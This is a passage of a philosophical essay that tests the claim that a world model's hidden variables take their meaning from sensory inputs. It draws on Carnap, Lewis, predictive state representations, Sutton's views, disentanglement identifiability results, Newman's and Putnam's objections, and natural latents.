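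All of these preserve what Leitgeb calls empirical content, which is the difference a statement's truth would make to possible experience. He doesn't claim that they preserve the conditions under which the statement is true, and he accepts that two statements with the same empirical content may differ in truth value. This is why he classes Quine's problem as one that a new *Aufbau* can avoid only by aiming lower. Roughly, the new system preserves content over histories but not content over environments. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the whole meaning of statements about lamps comes from experience.

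Lewis's method also doesn't require us to start from observations. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis (1970) calls the words that a theory introduces T-terms and all other words O-terms, and says that he isn't planning to define anything in "an observation language, whatever that is". The O-terms are the words we understood before the theory was introduced, and in the later paper he adds that the O doesn't stand for "observational". The detective's listeners already understood "station" and "painting", which don't name sensations. *Les termes théoriques de Carnap à Lewis* describes a related problem that Hilary Putnam had noticed with separating observational from theoretical language. The phrase "an object too small to be seen" uses only observational words, but it describes something nobody can see.

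The method therefore explains how new words can get their meaning from old ones, but not how the old ones got theirs. The blog post *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* finds two accounts of meaning in Lewis's work, the one based on roles and another based on conventions for using sentences, such as saying "it's raining" only when it is raining. The second could supply the words that the first needs, but it connects "it's raining" with rain, not specifically with how rain looks or sounds.

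### Could we start somewhere else?

Even if someone overcame all these difficulties and defined every concept from experience, this wouldn't show that experience is basic, because it might be possible to define them all from a different starting point too.

Carnap thought concepts could also be built from a basis other than experience. In the *Aufbau* he suggested starting from subatomic particles and their relations in space and time, or from points of space-time, and he didn't require these to be observable. He also considered defining a person's own mental states from the brain processes that accompany them, once neuroscience had advanced enough. In the 1961 preface he added a basis of physical things and their observable properties, which he thought especially suitable for science because people agree more about such properties than about private experiences. Leitgeb likewise says that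 his own basis is one of several, and that two bases might each be definable from the other.

For example, let d be the XOR of sensors s1 and s2, which is 1 when they differ. We can work out any one of these three variables from the other two, so any two define the third. To single out s1 and s2, we need another reason, such as the fact that they have wires attached. But that is a fact about causes, and we would need premise 4, or something like it, to draw a conclusion about meaning from it.

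Carnap's main reason for starting with experience was that we can know our own experiences without first knowing anything else. But that doesn't show that experience comes first in meaning, and even the claim about knowledge is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that Goodman also built a system from experience but rejected the idea that experience gives us anything indubitable. Many scholars now doubt that Carnap was trying to show that all knowledge reduces to sensation. Pincock's *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World* says that a reading by Michael Friedman and Alan Richardson has largely replaced this one. They think Carnap's main topic was objectivity, and how science can describe a common world even though each person starts from private experience. Their reading makes it easier to understand why Carnap was willing to change the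 basis.

### The smallest sets of words

With dictionaries, we can ask the question about starting points exactly. How many words would someone need to know already to learn all the others from their definitions? Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, using four English dictionaries of 47,147 to 248,466 words. Two were learners' dictionaries that were supposed to define everything with a controlled vocabulary of 2,000 words, but the researchers found that both also used words outside it.

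They represented each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word to the words it helps to define. They left out grammatical words such as "if" and used only the first meaning of each remaining word. Then they removed the words that don't appear in any definition. This left other words that no longer helped to define anything, so they repeated the step until they could remove no more. They call the remaining words the Kernel, which made up 7 and 8 percent of the learners' dictionaries and 12 percent of each of the other two.

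The Kernel is enough to define all the other words, but nobody would need to know all of it. Suppose a dictionary defines "good" as "not bad", "bad" as "not good" and "nice" as "good". "Nice" isn't in the Kernel, because it doesn't help to define any other word. Someone who knows either "good" or "bad" can learn everything else from the dictionary, but someone who knows neither can't learn either of them. In larger dictionaries too, a set of known words is enough to learn the rest if, and only if, it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions.

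It is very unlikely that any method can find the smallest such set quickly in every case. But some real dictionaries are small enough and have a convenient enough structure for the researchers' algorithms to find it. The smallest sets contained about 1 percent of the dictionary's words, or 15 percent of the Kernel. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (Picard, Lord and colleagues, 2013), an earlier analysis by the same group, had put them at about half the Kernel.

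Each dictionary studied has a huge number of these smallest sets. The three-word dictionary has two, {good} and {bad}. A dictionary with ten separate pairs like this would have 2^10, or 1,024, since we could choose either word from each pair. The words in these sets aren't the most concrete ones. About half of each set comes from the Core, a large part of the Kernel in which definitions lead from every word to every other. People tend to learn Core words early and use them often, but on average these words are about as concrete as the words outside the Kernel.

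Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that we have to learn some words through the senses. For example, someone has to see the colour to know what "ochre" refers to. This may well be true, but we can't tell from the network of definitions which of the smallest sets we learned that way, or whether the senses were involved at all. A French speaker who had translations of the words in one of these sets could, in principle, learn the rest of the dictionary from them just as well.

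## Is everything else in a world model computed from its inputs?

We can choose where to start a system of definitions. Daniel C's argument chooses by looking at how a model computes its values. The argument's third premise is that everything else in a world model derives from the sensory variables, which derive from nothing else in it. This is true of some calculations, but many models also compute sensory variables from other variables.

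### Two directions of calculation

When the lamp program receives the readings 11, it calculates from them that h is almost certainly 1. This inference goes from the readings to h, which matches the premise.

The program can also generate readings. It picks h at random and then makes each reading match h nine times out of ten. Over many repetitions, about 41 percent of the pairs will be 11, as in the real room. A model that can produce readings from h in this way is called a generative model. Inferring h and generating readings use the same numbers, because the program can't infer h unless it already has a figure for how often each sensor matches h.

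A defender can correctly reply that the recorded readings still come from the sensors, whatever the program calculates, so the premise holds for them. But the program also predicts readings. When it has received only s1 = 1, it uses h to calculate that s2 will be 1 with probability 0.82. The next reading can confirm this prediction only if "s2 = 1" means the same thing in the prediction and in the reading. So if the order of computation showed where meaning comes from, h would get its meaning from the readings and the readings would also get theirs from h.

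### Programs that output the observations

Solomonoff induction makes the generative direction especially clear. In its full form, it keeps every program whose output begins with the observations so far, instead of only the shortest one. It weights each L-bit program by 2^-L, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. To predict the next observation, it adds up the weights of the programs that output each possibility. When the observation arrives, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match it.

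Suppose the two sensors never make mistakes and the readings run 11, 11, 00, 00, 11, 11, and so on. One program could contain the whole list. Another could store a variable for the lamp, switch it every two minutes, and print it twice each minute. Once the list is long enough, the second program is shorter and has more weight. It computes the entire sensory history from the lamp variable, which is hidden.

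Daniel C relies on hypotheses of this kind near the end of the same dialogue, where he looks for a part of a program, P, that can stay mostly the same while an additional part, O, varies. Each combination of P and O has to reproduce the existing observations. Sensory histories therefore derive from P and O in these hypotheses, even though his proof derives everything from sensory histories.

He could reconcile the two by pointing out that a learner's current weights depend on its history. Given the starting weights and the observations so far, we can calculate which programs remain and how much weight each has. A state such as "the lamp program now has the most weight" therefore has content over histories, namely all the histories that would produce it. But every program was on the list before any observation arrived. The observations removed some programs and added none, so the surviving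 program "derives" from them only in a quite weak sense.

### States made of predictions

The premise fits best when a model has no hidden variables. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) describes such models for an agent that acts as well as observes. In a predictive state representation, the agent keeps a list of probabilities for what it would observe if it acted in certain ways. The usual approach instead assumes that the environment is always in one of several hidden states and tracks the probability of each. A simpler approach is to remember the last few actions and observations.

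Each item on the list is the probability of passing a test. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and the agent passes if it takes those actions and gets those observations. Researchers often call a small set of tests core tests if their probabilities are enough to work out the probability of every other test.

The paper's example has five positions in a row and two actions. The action f (float) moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the end. The action r (reset) sends it to the rightmost position. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise.

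Two tests are enough for this system. The first, r1, is "reset and observe 1", and the second, f0r1, is "float and observe 0, then reset and observe 1". Their probabilities depend on how many times the agent has floated since the last reset.

| Floats since the last reset | Probability of r1 | Probability of f0r1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
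| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

After one float, the system is still at the right-hand end half the time, because half of its moves would have taken it off the end. After two floats the probability is again 0.5, because it could have stayed put twice or gone left and come back, each with probability 0.25. The agent therefore can't tell one float from two using the probability of r1 alone, but the pair of probabilities is different in every row. After another float, the old probability of f0r1 becomes the new probability of r1, and after a reset the agent returns to the top row. The agent never has to represent the five positions. A record of any fixed length wouldn't be enough, because the agent might float for longer than the record lasts.

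The rule for updating these two numbers is not linear. Littman and colleagues focus on a linear version, in which the probability of any test is a fixed weighted sum of the probabilities of the core tests. Float and reset then needs five core tests, as many as it has positions. They prove that the linear version never needs more core tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. If there are n hidden states, we can describe any test by n numbers, its probabilities of success from each state. At most n such descriptions can be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Their algorithm lengthens tests one step at a time and keeps only those that are independent of the ones it already has.

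This is the best case for the premise because the agent's state is a function of its past actions and observations, and it describes only what the agent would observe. Daniel C takes the meaning of a state to be the class of histories that lead to it. Here, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they support the same predictions, which gives us a reason to group them together.

However, the proof starts from a hidden-state model and converts it into tests, and the paper leaves open how well an agent could learn the tests from data. The result shows that predictions can replace hidden states, but it doesn't follow that the hidden states meant nothing beyond those predictions.

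In the lamp room, a predictive state would lose information about whether the lamp is on. The lamp program treats each minute as independent, so this minute's readings don't change its predictions for the next. A predictive state would therefore be the same after 11 as after 00, although the original program gives h = 1 a probability of 0.99 after 11 and 0.01 after 00. The lamp was probably on in the first case and probably off in the second, and anyone could have checked by walking into the room. Someone who equates meaning with prediction can still say that nothing has been lost, since the difference will never show up in the program's future readings.

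### Sutton's claim about all knowledge

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, has since extended the idea to everything an agent knows about the world. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he described an agent's life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and said "the content of the knowledge is statements about the stream". According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he now describes knowledge as beliefs about options. An option is a way of behaving with a condition for stopping, such as walking forward until you touch a wall.

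Ring (2021) proposes the strongest form of the view in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, where all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. To say "my keys are in my pocket" is to predict that I will feel them if I put my hand there. Ring builds more abstract knowledge out of general value functions, which predict a signal under a given way of behaving, with a discount for delay. Suppose the signal is 1 when a robot bumps into a wall, the behaviour is walking forward, and each step of delay halves the value. A bump on the next step then counts as 1, on the second as 0.5, and on the third as 0.25, so the prediction indicates how near the wall is. One prediction can also be the signal for another, and in a thought experiment Ring stacks twelve layers of them, from pixels and touch up to rooms and floor plans.

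In his 2022 talk *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton argues that agents get information about the world only through their sensors, and concludes that everything we know about the world is a fact about our experience. This argument goes from how we learn things to what our knowledge is about, and the example of the fever and the thermometer has already shown that these can differ. Sutton admits that there is "quite a gap" between predicting experience and knowing, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and he hopes that predictions about options will close it.

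Even the statement that my keys are in my pocket is hard to turn into predictions about experience. If my hand is numb, I won't feel the keys, but they are still there. Ring could add the condition that my hand isn't numb, but we would then have to turn that condition, and similar ones about gloves and holes in the lining, into predictions too. Perhaps an agent with enough predictions could cover all of these cases, but nobody has shown how to write them out, even for keys.

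Sutton also says that, apart from reward, experience has meaning only through its relationship to other experience. On this view, a reading like s1 = 1 has no meaning on its own. The sensory variables might still be basic taken together, which is all Daniel C concluded in step 5. But Sutton's position is incompatible with the stronger claim that each one is basic by itself.

### Can a prediction be accurate and useless?

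Some researchers who work on general value functions doubt that good predictions are enough for knowledge. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, compared two ways of predicting the elbow angle of a robotic arm over the next few seconds. One method's predictions rose and fell before the angle did. The other method's predictions only followed the current angle, but had the lower error.

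Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, found the same problem in Minecraft. Their agent moved around a square pen, where it could see 100 pixels of the image in front of it and feel whether it was touching something. It had to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version of the prediction used the pixels, while the other had only a single constant input, so it could do little more than follow the latest touch. Over 250,000 steps, the constant-input version accumulated less error, according to an estimate the agent could calculate as it learned. The researchers then used each version to learn what the agent would touch if it turned left or right. Error built up at roughly the same rate in both cases, but the predictions based on the constant input were far worse when compared with the actual walls.

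Kearney and Pilarski connect this with an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Someone drives through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The belief "that's a barn" is true, but many philosophers deny that it's knowledge, because the driver would have believed the same thing about the fakes. Whether we count the driver as reliable depends on which barns we include. Likewise, an agent's accuracy depends on which situations we test it in, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world determines which situations are the right ones.

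These results are mainly about knowledge, and a prediction can have content without being knowledge, as false predictions do. But the Minecraft experiment raises a question about content. Both versions were meant to predict what the agent would feel if it reached out. If that purpose fixes their content, they mean the same thing, and the version with the constant input just predicts it badly. If content depends instead on which histories produce its values, that version seems to be about what the agent felt recently. The designers know what they meant it to predict, but grounding was supposed to work without that kind of outside interpretation.

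In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs to argue that meaning requires applying a general idea to a particular case. They argue that a general value function can't do this because it blends all of an agent's experiences of a situation into one expectation. The agent can't use it to recognize a wall as the same one it bumped into ten steps ago. They suggest that a model relating many predictions to one another might make this possible. Their objection depends partly on Peirce's theory, and they acknowledge that other theories of signs don't require generality. The objection suggests that a collection of separate predictions isn't enough for an ontology, but it doesn't rule out more complicated functions of the sensory history, which Daniel C's induction allows.

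### What doesn't come from the inputs?

Daniel C pairs each value with the function that computed it. If the program uses XOR, the readings determine whether the value is 1 or 0, but they don't determine that the program uses XOR. So even for inference, premise 3 is true of a model's values but not of its functions. This leaves open whether the functions, and everything else that doesn't come from observation, add content or only select among contents that the inputs already provide.

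In one minute, two binary sensors can produce four pairs of readings, and these pairs can form 2^4 = 16 different sets. If we define the content of a state as the set of pairs that would produce it, every state in that minute has one of these 16 contents, whatever function the model computes. Everything in the model except the inputs only selects among these 16, but that follows from how we defined content. "The lamp is on" isn't one of the 16, because the lamp could be on or off whichever pair arrives.

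An agent needs starting probabilities, or a prior, before it can update on observations. *World model*, an introduction to the topic in agent foundations, describes a typical agent as starting with a class of possible worlds and then updating on its observations. In Solomonoff induction, shorter programs get more weight, so the weights depend on the programming language, since a program may be short in one language and long in another. Even if translation never adds more than 100 bits, changing the language can multiply or divide a program's weight by as much as 2^100. But the change doesn't remove any program from the list, and enough data can outweigh it when two programs make different predictions, so the prior here seems only to select among programs.

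When two models make the same predictions, the data can't correct the prior. The two light sensors would agree just as often if s1 always matched h and s2 matched it 82 percent of the time. If s1 then read 1 and s2 read 0, a program with this model would be certain that h is 1, while the original program would give it a probability of 0.5. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which observations settle such a choice, but in the lamp program the programmer settled it by assuming that the sensors were equally good. This assumption, which didn't come from the readings, helps determine what h stands for.

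Architecture, the fixed form of a model, limits the choices further. An agent that remembers only its last three steps can't represent float and reset exactly, whatever data it gets. Innate structure can even supply a variable, as when the programmer writes h into the lamp program before any readings arrive. Sutton replies to such cases that everything is about experience, even though not everything is learned from it. This is a good reply if content over histories is the right notion, because we can say which readings would raise the probability of h before any arrive. But it separates what a variable is about from where it came from, so a defender who accepts it can't also argue that h must be about the readings because it was derived from them.

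The agent's own actions cause a more direct problem. In the float and reset example, the agent learns nothing from observing 0 after a float, since it always does. If it observes 0 after a reset, it learns that the system was not at the right-hand end. The sensory input is the same in both cases, so the agent can learn from it only if it knows which action it just took. We could give the agent its last action as an extra input, as Sutton does in his diagrams. But that input would come from the agent's own choices, so it would not be underived in the way premise 3 requires. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats perception and action as inseparable.

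Goals mostly determine which predictions an agent learns. It has time to learn only some of the possible ones, and Kearney and colleagues argue that the ones worth having are those that help it decide what to do. Reward is a harder case. Sutton counts it as part of sensation, but a special part that is good. A reward of 1 and a touch reading of 1 could be identical electrical signals. One of them is a reward because the agent changes its behaviour to get more of it. So at least one input seems to get some of its meaning from how the rest of the agent uses it.

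### Does built-in structure say anything about the world?

An empiricist might accept all of this but reply that built-in structure shapes learning without representing anything about the world. A camera's lens affects every photograph but isn't a picture of anything. According to The Tech, Sutton aims to design an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns the rest.

This reply may work for a general learning rule, but not for a prior that makes definite predictions. Before the first reading, the lamp program predicts that the two sensors will agree in 82 minutes out of 100. If they agree in only 50, the prediction was wrong, and it could hardly be wrong if the prior had no content. Sutton himself told Patel that prior knowledge is supposed to be an initial belief about what the truth is.

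The empiricist does better to admit that built-in structure can have content but insist that the content is always about experience. On that view, the lamp program's prior represents only how often the sensors will agree. But the program with h and the rival program with a table of four percentages both represent that. The program with h also seems to represent the sensors as agreeing because they both respond to the same thing.

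## Do observations fix what the hidden variables stand for?

The lamp program treats its two sensors as equally good, but another program that treats sensor 1 as error-free can predict the same readings. Further readings from these sensors could never show which program is correct. A hidden variable is identifiable if the distribution of observations determines it, up to a stated set of relabellings. Two sensors are not enough to make the hidden variable h identifiable.

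Three sensors can be enough. A sensor's score is the fraction of minutes in which it matches h minus the fraction in which it doesn't, so a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8. The agreement score of two sensors is the fraction of minutes in which they match each other minus the fraction in which they don't. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, and just as often when h is 0 as when it is 1, then the agreement score of any two sensors is the product of their individual scores. Sensors 1 and 2 agree 82 percent of the time, so their agreement score is 0.64, which could be 0.8 × 0.8 or 1 × 0.64. If a third sensor agrees with each of the others 82 percent of the time, all three products are 0.64, so the individual scores must all be 0.8 or all be −0.8. The negative solution is the positive one with the 0s and 1s of h swapped.

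This calculation relies on the assumption about mistakes, so the scores will be wrong if sunlight from a window sometimes makes all three sensors err at once. The problem usually can't be detected from the three agreement rates, because three adjustable scores can match almost any three rates of this kind.

Few researchers mind that the labels 0 and 1 stay undetermined. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) separates strong identifiability, where only one model fits the data, from identifiability up to equivalence, where the models that fit differ only in ways that preserve "the relevant world-model semantics". It treats strong identifiability as rarely the right target, since the possibility of changing units is enough to rule it out. That seems sensible, but someone has to decide which changes preserve the semantics before applying the weaker definition, so a theorem that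 proves identifiability up to equivalence can't explain where the semantics came from.

### Rotating two hidden variables

With two continuous hidden variables, observations leave open much more than a swap of labels. Suppose a camera photographs the lamp, which varies in brightness and height. A model represents these with two independent variables, z1 and z2, each following a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder, g, turns each pair of values into an image, x = g(z1, z2).

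Now define two new variables by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2.

| Scene | z1 (brightness) | z2 (height) | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter than average, average height | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Average brightness, higher than average | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brighter and higher than average | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones. The variances of u1 and u2 are both (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z2 minus half the variance of z1, which is 0, and Gaussian variables that come from a rotation like this are independent if their covariance is 0. We can also see this from the joint density of z1 and z2, which is proportional to exp(−(z1² + z2²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

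A second model can therefore draw u1 and u2 as independent standard Gaussians and use an adjusted decoder, which first turns the axes back and then applies g:

x = g((u1 − u2)/√2, (u1 + u2)/√2).

The rotated model produces the same images with the same frequencies, but neither of its variables is brightness or height. If someone brightens the lamp without moving it, both u1 and u2 change. Any other angle would work too, so infinitely many models fit the images equally well.

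### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied disentanglement, the attempt to train a network so that each of its variables follows one factor in the world. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a joint density, the theorem provides infinitely many one-to-one transformations that keep their distribution the same but make every new variable depend on every old one. If a model with the old variables fits the observations, so does a model with the new ones. A method that uses only observations can't determine which of the two models produced them, so its variables must be entangled with those of at least one.

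The result doesn't depend on Gaussians, which only make it easier to see. If brightness and height are uniform instead, we can stretch each into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into uniform variables, provided the decoder is flexible enough to undo all this. If the decoder can only scale and add its inputs, a rotation can be detected, because the possible values of two uniform variables fill a square, which a 45-degree turn makes into a diamond. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that independent sources are identifiable in this linear case, provided they aren't Gaussian.

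Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs inductive biases, built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others, and that these must suit the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods of the time on seven sets of images, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. Method and setting together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without already knowing the true factors. When they chose settings using one data set and one measure of success and tried them on others, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 54.9 percent of trials.

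Those methods date from 2017 and 2018, so we can infer little about current methods from the figures. The theorem still holds, and most later researchers in this area have looked for assumptions under which it does not apply.

### What do added assumptions recover?

One approach uses interventions. Suppose someone has a knob that changes only the lamp's brightness and another that changes only its height. Turning the first knob changes the distribution of z1 but not z2, while it changes the distributions of both u1 and u2. A learner that assumes each intervention affects a single hidden variable can therefore reject the rotated model.

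*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several results of this sort. Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, without telling the learner which variable had changed. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) did not need pairs and allowed very general decoders, but assumed that the hidden variables affect one another linearly and with Gaussian noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and worked out what a learner can recover and what stays undetermined.

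These methods need varied data. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), if interventions change one hidden variable at a time, the number of environments must grow at least in proportion to the number of hidden variables. Changing several at once could in principle reduce the number of environments needed. The paper also points out that proofs of identifiability have advanced further than methods that provably find the right answer as a finite dataset grows.

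Another approach assumes that dependencies are sparse. Suppose one pixel depends only on z1 and another only on z2. Rotating the two variables makes both pixels depend on both variables, so a preference for few dependencies favours the original pair. Lachapelle and colleagues applied a similar idea to change over time, assuming that each hidden variable depends on only a few variables from the step before. According to *World Action Verifier* (2026), they showed that a learner then recovers the hidden variables, up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each, if the observations determine the hidden state and the pattern of dependencies meets a further condition.

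The ambiguity in the rotation example also arises in much newer systems. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) describes a result by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero from the same year. If the hidden variables are Gaussian, a model that learns by passively predicting one observation from another can recover them up to a rotation or reflection. The paper itself studies agents that act, and gives conditions, including enough variety in the actions, under which the data determine both the representation and the average effect of each action.

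*DSReg* (2026) starts from the same Gaussian assumption and uses sparsity to choose the rotation, so that a learner recovers each hidden variable individually. This fails for factors that affect exactly the same things. If the lamp's brightness and height did, we would need extra information to separate them. The paper claims that the method uses only structure already in the observations. That is true in a sense, but the observations contain equally definite structure for the rotated variables. Sparsity identifies the real factors only if their effects are sparse.

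The same is true of interventions. Suppose two cranks replace the two knobs. One crank raises the lamp while brightening it, and the other raises the lamp while dimming it. The first changes only u1 and the second only u2. A learner that assumes one variable per intervention will now choose the rotated pair, even though the lamp and the camera have not changed. In both rooms, the data determine what the variables stand for, but only together with an assumption about how the controls divide up the room.

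A learner might not need every hidden variable. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) argues that weaker assumptions are enough if the learner seeks only the variables that matter for a given task. But then the task helps determine which variables the model has, and the task doesn't come from the observations.

### Worlds that an agent can't tell apart

Identifiability results usually assume that some true set of hidden variables produced the data, and establish whether a learner can find it. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, instead consider all the worlds that would look the same to an agent. They want to test AI agents in simulations, which can leave out anything that makes no difference to the agent inside.

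They define the agent's interface as the probabilities of outcomes given each possible sequence of actions, and a world model as any process with internal states that generates those probabilities. In their example, a robot can move the front card of a deck to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. One world model tracks the order of the whole deck, which takes 13! states, or about 6.2 billion, for 13 cards.

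A much smaller model is enough. Rosas and colleagues suggest storing only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states. This works only for the first pass through the deck. After that, the colours repeat in the same order, so the model also has to store the order. If the robot knows how many cards of each colour there are, the model needs at most 16,383 states, one for each possible string of up to 13 colours. The robot couldn't tell by any experiment which model was running, however intelligent it was. It also couldn't rule out that it was turning a wheel with 13 red and black panels, which someone rearranged at random whenever the robot chose to "shuffle".

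One of their theorems helps the case for identifying content with classes of histories. A model is predictive if its states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the past already provides. Merging the states that behave alike in any predictive model of an interface always produces the same model, apart from the names of its states. Each state of the merged model is a class of histories that support the same predictions, as in the predictive state representations that Littman and colleagues described. So if an agent that thinks about cards and one that thinks about a wheel both predict perfectly and merge the states that behave alike, they will sort their histories into the same classes, which involve neither cards nor a wheel.

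Preferring the smallest model doesn't always let us choose between such worlds, because a model that isn't predictive can have several different smallest versions if the only way to shrink it is to merge states. Rosas and colleagues can always find the minimum number of states if they allow negative numbers in place of some probabilities. But the resulting hidden states are hard to interpret, since nothing can be in a state with a probability of −0.2.

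### Newman's objection

Philosophers found a similar problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell held that we know the world behind our perceptions only by its structure. We know the pattern of relations among the things in it, but not what those things are like. Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all.

Suppose we know only that some relation links three things in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third. Any three things fit this description, because in logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and any pairs will do. With a sofa, a lamp and a door, for example, the relation that holds between the sofa and the lamp, between the lamp and the door, and in no other case forms a chain. We can do the same for any pattern and any set of the right size, by matching each thing with a place in the pattern and relating two things whenever their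 places are related. So if we claim only that some relation with the pattern exists, we have said only how many things the world contains.

Russell's claim left every relation unspecified. Defining a new word by its role is more informative because it keeps the meanings of the old words fixed, but Newman's objection is still a problem. Suppose h stands for whatever equals 1 half the time and matches each sensor independently nine times out of ten. Over 10,000 typical minutes, the readings are 11 in 4,100 minutes, 00 in 4,100, 10 in 900 and 01 in 900. We can label 4,050 of the 11s, 50 of the 00s and half of each mixed group with a 1, and the rest with a 0. These labels fit the description exactly, since each sensor matches them in 9,000 minutes and the mismatches are independent as required. But we made the labels up from the readings, and we could do the same with those readings even if the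 room had no lamp.

A defender can add that h must be something that causes the readings. This rules out the labels, which don't cause anything. It also goes beyond structure, because the meaning of "causes" has to come from outside the structure.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that the problem would remain even if we knew which sentences of our language were true in every possible situation. The argument reassigns words to things:

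1. Start with the ordinary interpretation, on which "the lamp" refers to the lamp, "the sofa" refers to the sofa, and "is on" applies to anything switched on.
2. Choose any one-to-one exchange of the things in the world. For example, exchange the lamp with the sofa and leave everything else in place.
3. Let each name refer to whatever we exchanged for its old referent, so that "the lamp" refers to the sofa.
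4. Let each predicate apply to a thing if it used to apply to the thing's counterpart, so that "is on" applies to the sofa whenever the lamp is on.
5. "The lamp is on" is now true in exactly the same minutes as before. So is every other sentence, since the changes to names and predicates always cancel out.

Putnam concluded that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what their words refer to. In his argument, a change in what the predicates refer to cancels the change in what the names refer to, just as a change in the decoder cancels the rotation of the variables. Putnam's change is more drastic because it makes names refer to different objects, whereas the rotated variables are still about the lamp.

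A natural reply is that "lamp" refers to lamps because lamps cause us to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. David Lewis objected that a causal account of reference requires lamps to actually cause our use of the word, not just that the sentence "lamps cause our use of 'lamp'" come out true on some interpretation. Lewis seems right, because a wire that runs from a sensor to the program still connects them however we reinterpret the word "wire".

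### Are some things easier to mean?

In the 1980s Lewis himself proposed, without relying on causes, that some properties are more eligible than others to be what our words mean. The most eligible are the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, which make for real similarities between things. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these would be. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances making what we say true or reasonable with giving our words eligible meanings.

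This deals well with the strange interpretations. The new meaning of "is on" is roughly "is the sofa while the lamp is on, or is the lamp while the sofa is on, or is some other thing that is on". We need the old property to define the new one, so the new one is less natural. The invented labels for the 10,000 minutes are even less natural, since we can specify most of them only by listing them.

But the length of a definition depends on the language it is written in. If we took the strange property as a basic term, the ordinary one would need a long definition. Lewis answered that naturalness is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on our choice of language. If he is right, something outside the agent's model helps fix what its variables mean, contrary to premise 2 of Daniel C's argument. We could stay inside the model by using simplicity in the agent's own code instead of naturalness.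 But that simplicity changes with the programming language, and the agent's language might be one that treats the strange property as basic.

Eligibility also helps less with the rotation. We might say that the lamp's brightness and height are more natural than their mixtures, but the choice is harder for two equal weights joined by a spring and sliding along a rail. If the hidden variables are the weights' positions, turning the axes by 45 degrees gives, apart from scale, the position of the midpoint and the distance between the weights. Physicists routinely use this second pair because it simplifies the equations of motion. Both pairs look natural, and it is hard to believe that only one is eligible to be what the hidden variables stand for.

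### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell begin with W. V. Quine's observation that models can make all the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. They ask when an agent can still be sure that its hidden variables will translate into another agent's, without deciding which properties are natural in Lewis's sense.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X1 and X2. They may observe other things too, but they must agree on how to divide the pair into X1 and X2. Each agent explains the connection between X1 and X2 with a hidden variable that satisfies mediation, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent once we know the variable's value. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that we could work out its value from either X1 or X2 alone. The temperature of a gas is approximately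 a natural latent. We can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once we have it, knowing the exact positions and motions of the molecules in one portion barely helps us predict those in a distant one.

The theorem states that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable has to carry all the information that X1 and X2 share. By redundancy, X1 and X2 each determine the value of Alice's variable, so that value is part of the shared information and we can recover it from Bob's variable. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X1 itself as his hidden variable, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent once we know X1, and he could use X2 for the same reason. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if X1 and X2 each determine it. If Bob's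 variable is also a natural latent, the two variables are functions of each other.

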